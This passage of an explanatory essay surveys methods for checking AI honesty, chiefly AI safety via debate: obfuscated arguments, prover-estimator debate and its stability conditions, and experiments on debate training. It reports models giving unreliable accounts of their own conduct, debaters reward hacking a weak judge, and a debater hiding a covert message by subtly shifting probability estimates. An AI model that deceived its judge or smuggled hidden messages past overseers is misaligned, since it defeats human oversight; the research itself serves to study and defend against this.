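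Coverage and error rates also depend on the mix of questions. If the test had 20 weak messages and 180 strong ones, and Model A behaved as before, it would answer 19 weak messages correctly and 9 strong ones wrongly. Its error rate would rise from 5 to 32 per cent, while the difference between its abstention rates would still be 90 points. An evaluator should report results for the two sets separately, so that readers can estimate the rates for their own mix.

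Mistakes by an AI judge can shrink that difference. Lim and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on 200 replies, and the two agreed on 89 per cent. The judge sometimes marked direct answers as abstentions and failed to mark replies that rejected a premise with a plain "no". It still marked 44 per cent of replies as abstentions, close to the human figure of 46, because the errors largely cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel in the message experiment. If a judge misread 11 per cent of replies in each set at random, Model A would appear to abstain on about 15 weak messages and 85 strong ones, and its difference would fall from 90 points to 70. A program that looks for a four-digit number in the reply would avoid most of these errors, though a person should still read hedged replies.

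### Proving ignorance

An evaluator can't settle whether a model really didn't know the answer by asking it afterwards, because the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models' accounts of their own conduct can be unreliable.

A person can prove that they know a password by typing it in, but failing to type it in doesn't prove that they don't know it. In *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding*, Deshpande and Kalai (2018) asked whether anyone can prove that they don't know something. They found that a person can do this for certain mathematical problems if they generate the problem in a prescribed way.

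People who make up a problem can usually start from the solution. For example, someone who multiplies two primes already knows the factors. A simplified example shows one way to avoid this. In arithmetic modulo a suitable large prime, it is easy to calculate g^x from x, but no one knows a practical way to recover x from the result. Suppose a public random draw produces a number h, so that nobody knows which power of g it is. A prover picks a secret random number r, publishes y = h^r, and proves that she made y this way. If she knew a number z for which y = g^z, she could divide z by r (using modular arithmetic) to find the power of g that gives h. Since nobody can feasibly find that power, she doesn't know z.

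Deshpande and Kalai's method covers problems that, like this example, are hard on average and for which anyone who could solve random cases could solve every case. The proof can be a single message if everyone has access to the same public random string. Because the problems must be hard, the method rests on an unproved assumption that they are, and it applies only to problems it generates. It couldn't show that a model is unable to read an encrypted letter that a user pastes in, because the model might have seen the key somewhere else.

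An evaluator can still borrow the idea of using randomness the model has never had access to. If the evaluator generates the keys after the model's training has ended and keeps them on another machine, the evaluator has good reason to believe the model doesn't have them, whatever it outputs. The remaining assumptions are that the cipher is strong and that nothing leaked.

Nobody can run the same test on the potter's meal, because nobody knows the answer. But an archaeologist with an unpublished tablet listing what some workers in Ur ate on a particular day could run a similar test by asking a model what they ate that day. "I know of no record of that" would be an honest reply, but the archaeologist could prove the model wrong if it said "No record survives."

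## What if an argument depends on a step that nobody can check?

For most hard questions, nobody has planted an answer that an evaluator could check a model's reply against, so the evaluator has only the model's argument. If that argument has thousands of steps, a person can't read it all, and the conclusion may depend on a step that nobody can check.

AI debate is one proposal for judging such arguments. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems against each other. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because only one can win, each gains by exposing the other's errors.

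The judge can be much weaker than the debaters, because the debaters narrow their disagreement until it is small enough to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. They trace the function, disagree about a single call to a software library, and finally dispute which version of the library the live system uses. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

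Proponents of debate hope that honest arguments will win, because a false conclusion must rest on a false step and the opponent can lead the judge to it. In support, Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the false step.

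### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone in the exchange to find, even if they know it exists.

Factoring is a simple example. Suppose N is a 2048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes of equal length. Alice, a dishonest AI debater, claims that N is prime. Bob, an honest one, runs a standard test, which quickly shows that N is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The smaller factor could be any of roughly 10^308 numbers. Alice divides these into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Nine of these subclaims are true and one is false, but Bob can't identify the false one without making progress towards factoring N, which nobody can do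 in practice.

If Bob has to challenge one subclaim, he has a one in ten chance of picking the false one. Alice then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and Bob picks again. After about 308 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can test by division. The chance that this number is the factor is about one in 10^308, so the judge almost certainly finds that it doesn't divide N. Alice's last subclaim is then true, and she wins.

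Bob's honest answer is "There is a flaw in this argument, but I can't locate it." This is true and he has excellent evidence for it, but he still loses if the rules require a debater to point to the flaw. Changing the rules to accept this answer wouldn't help, because a dishonest debater could say the same about every sound argument. Barnes and Christiano show this by reversing the roles. An honest debater argues that N is not prime by running the test and proving in two steps that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater replies that one of the steps must be wrong, but that he doesn't know which.

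Checking a few steps at random barely helps the judge. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flawed step. If the judge checks ten steps and finds nothing wrong, the probability of a flaw falls only from 50 to 49.7 per cent.

Barnes and Christiano expect debate to still work in the factoring example, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, and so that Bob's failure to find the flaw means little. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, such as one about icebergs, because they could apparently build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater has either a true claim to defend or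 enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Honest arguments about the same questions were long too. Two had around 30 steps with less than half of each written out, and judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be short, or stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

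### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, a person could help train a model to write legal contracts by judging a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract.

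This defeats Alice's argument about N, because she would have to write out about 10^308 divisions. But it also excludes many honest arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach a conclusion by a short route of its own, while the version a person could check is too long for the AI to write. Human experts have a similar problem when long experience makes them rightly confident in an answer that they can't justify to a layperson step by step.

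The debaters can avoid writing everything out by expanding only the parts they dispute. However, that brings back the obfuscated arguments.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published in June 2025, changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

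In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. He has to say how the subclaims are related as well as how likely each one is, because ten independent subclaims with a 90 per cent chance each would all be true 35 per cent of the time. By Bob's account, the ten subclaims can't all be true, so N is certainly not prime.

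Now Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities. In a simplified one-round version, if Alice says that a probability is too low, the reward is

(1 if the subclaim is true, 0 if it is false) − Bob's probability.

Suppose Alice picks a range at random and says "too low". Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so the average is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the signs and also averages zero. Alice could do better only by knowing something about where the factor is. Bob therefore no longer loses by saying "There is a flaw, but I can't locate it", because Bob can express this as a set of probabilities that Alice can't improve on.

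The full method scores every round. In each round before the last, it compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by Bob's estimates for its parts, and penalises Bob if they differ. The possible rewards also grow from round to round, so an honest Alice that catches a dishonest Bob late in the debate gains more than it lost earlier.

The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels of subclaims, and let ρ measure how delicate the argument is.

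- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument isn't too delicate, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with a moderate amount of extra computing power keeps Alice's average reward to at most P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a small allowance for error.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice has an expected reward of at least 1/256. If Alice is wrong about one question in five, the average reward is at most 0.8/256 plus η, so honesty has the higher expected reward as long as η is small enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if nearly all the questions meet the theorem's conditions, Alice will answer nearly all of them correctly once training reaches an equilibrium, in which Alice's strategy does well against Bob's best response.

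The "moderate" extra computing power grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The theorem also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The proof constructs Bob using the correct answers, so nobody can follow the same procedure for questions whose answers nobody can obtain. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a similar Bob.

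### Delicate arguments

The condition on ρ is called stability. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and that the errors may coincide in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

For example, suppose that 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Overturning 15 of them at random gives each a 25 per cent chance of being overturned and always removes the majority. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to change as any one of those studies, so ρ is 4. Alice's argument about the ten ranges is more fragile, because one error is enough to change the conclusion. Overturning one subclaim at random gives each a 10 per cent chance of being overturned but always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

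The original 2025 theorem mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the answers to other subclaims. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability, as above.

Suppose N really is prime and an honest Alice argues for this using the same ten subclaims, all true. A dishonest Bob can still say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. Bob is completely wrong about N, but Alice can show only that his probability for any one subclaim is off by 0.1. Bob can therefore use the same probabilities to defeat the argument whether or not N is prime.

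This is why the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The half of the theorem that limits a dishonest Alice doesn't assume stability, so a false argument still loses on average even if it is unstable. But an unstable true argument may lose too. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe this result as the method returning no answer, and note that the method wouldn't be very useful if it abstained on a large share of questions.

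An honest Alice can avoid this by finding a stable argument for the same conclusion, if there is one. Mathematical proofs are usually delicate, since a single wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in the proof-checking language Lean and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Honest guesses when no perfect answer exists

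The theorem guarantees correct answers only if Alice can answer all the subclaims. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the theorems guarantee nothing about the output on problems with no perfect answer, so the debate "could output anything". Stability and safety ensure that Alice earns little for an answer that can't be supported, but they don't ensure that she gives her best guess.

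The friend's page-long encrypted letter is an example of this gap, because neither debater can find the key that would prove whether the answer is YES or NAY. Bob can use the emails to report a 70 per cent chance of YES, but the rules require Alice to claim yes or no, and we can't tell from the theorem which she will choose.

In such cases, UK AISI hopes to guarantee honesty, a weaker property than correctness. It tentatively defines a model as honest if small circuits, which can consult the AI models themselves, do barely better than chance at telling the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones. A circuit does no better than chance if it flags right answers as often as wrong ones.

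Suppose that a model reads many letters like the friend's, each with emails that make YES 70 per cent likely.

| Model | What a small test could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has no key and always says YES | Nothing useful, since nothing it can read separates the YES letters from the NAY letters | Passes |
| Has no key and tosses a coin | Flag every NAY, which catches 70 per cent of wrong answers and only 30 per cent of right ones | Fails |
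| Has the key but always says YES | Decrypt the letter | Fails |
| Has no key, always says YES, and only 65,536 keys are possible | Try every key | Depends on what counts as small |

The definition gives sensible results for the first three models. A model may guess wrongly when the answer is out of reach, but it may not ignore the emails or the key. The last row shows that somebody has to decide how much work an honest model should do before it guesses. If 65,536 trials count as small, a model that guesses without trying the keys fails the test.

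Read literally, the definition also fails some honest models. Suppose the emails make YES 95 per cent likely for half the letters and 50 per cent likely for the rest. A model without the keys says YES every time, which is the best it can do. A test that flags every letter in the 50 per cent group would catch 91 per cent of the wrong answers and only 34 per cent of the right ones. The test would do far better than chance just by separating harder questions from easier ones.

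One way to fix this is to have the model give probabilities. It would then fail only if the test could distinguish the real answers from random ones drawn using the model's probabilities. A model that assigns 95 per cent to the first half and 50 to the second would pass, because a small test would find the same pattern in the real and random answers. Computer scientists call this property outcome indistinguishability, and the proof for prover-estimator debate uses a close variant of it to construct Bob's estimates. A model without the key can therefore answer "70 per cent" about the friend's letter and pass.

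### A simpler method and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob then shows that the argument is too delicate, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

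If Alice lies about the majority in the drug example, she must have misdescribed at least 15 of the 60 studies she counts as supporting the drug. Checking one of the 60 at random would therefore find a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time, and ten independent choices would find at least one about 94 per cent of the time. If Alice had claimed a majority of 50 studies to 49, a single error could reverse it, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can instead object that the claim is too delicate. The same objection defeats Alice's ten ranges if the limit on ρ is below 10, so Bob never has to look for the factor.

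With d levels of subclaims, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, whereas a full search with 99 subclaims per claim would have to check 970,299 final claims. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can ask for human judgements but can't inspect how people make them. Delicate arguments are therefore a problem for this whole approach, not only for one set of rules. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) explores an alternative that needs no honest opponent but requires whoever supplies the judgements to sign each one digitally.

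### Debate in practice

In experiments, people seem to benefit from debate more reliably than weaker AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. By design, about half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two statements, didn't improve their accuracy.

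Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, although that drop could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat a single adviser in tests on code, logic and mathematics, but only if the judge was capable enough.

Debaters can also learn to fool the judge during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without an opponent, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded the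 model using the correct answers.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real flaws. This could be a bigger problem for an obfuscated argument, where the honest objection is complicated.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped conveying useful information, rather than settling into the honest behaviour that the theory describes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that Bob responds nearly as well as possible, but it shows that ordinary training may not get Bob to do so.

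### What else the debaters convey

A debate that reaches the right verdict can still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, using evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Every statement may be accurate and the verdict correct, but nobody has examined who is to blame.

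Holland and colleagues analyse a version of doubly-efficient debate in which one debater estimates a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any estimate that is too far off. The first debater can hide a message by shifting every estimate slightly up or down. For example, suppose the true probabilities are all 50 per cent and each estimate sets the odds of a random yes or no. A shift of one percentage point is too small to challenge, but over 10,000 rounds it would produce about 100 extra yeses or noes. An observer who counted the answers could tell the direction of the shift about 98 per cent of the time.

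Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over many recent rounds as well as a single large error. Under this rule, a debater in their model that persistently shifts its estimates by a large enough amount wins at most one debate in 150, while one that reports its estimates unshifted wins at least three in five when its claim is true. Averaging over more rounds catches smaller shifts but requires more work from the judge. The remedy also covers only this way of sending a hidden message, so a debater could still send one by choosing which true facts about the bridge to mention.
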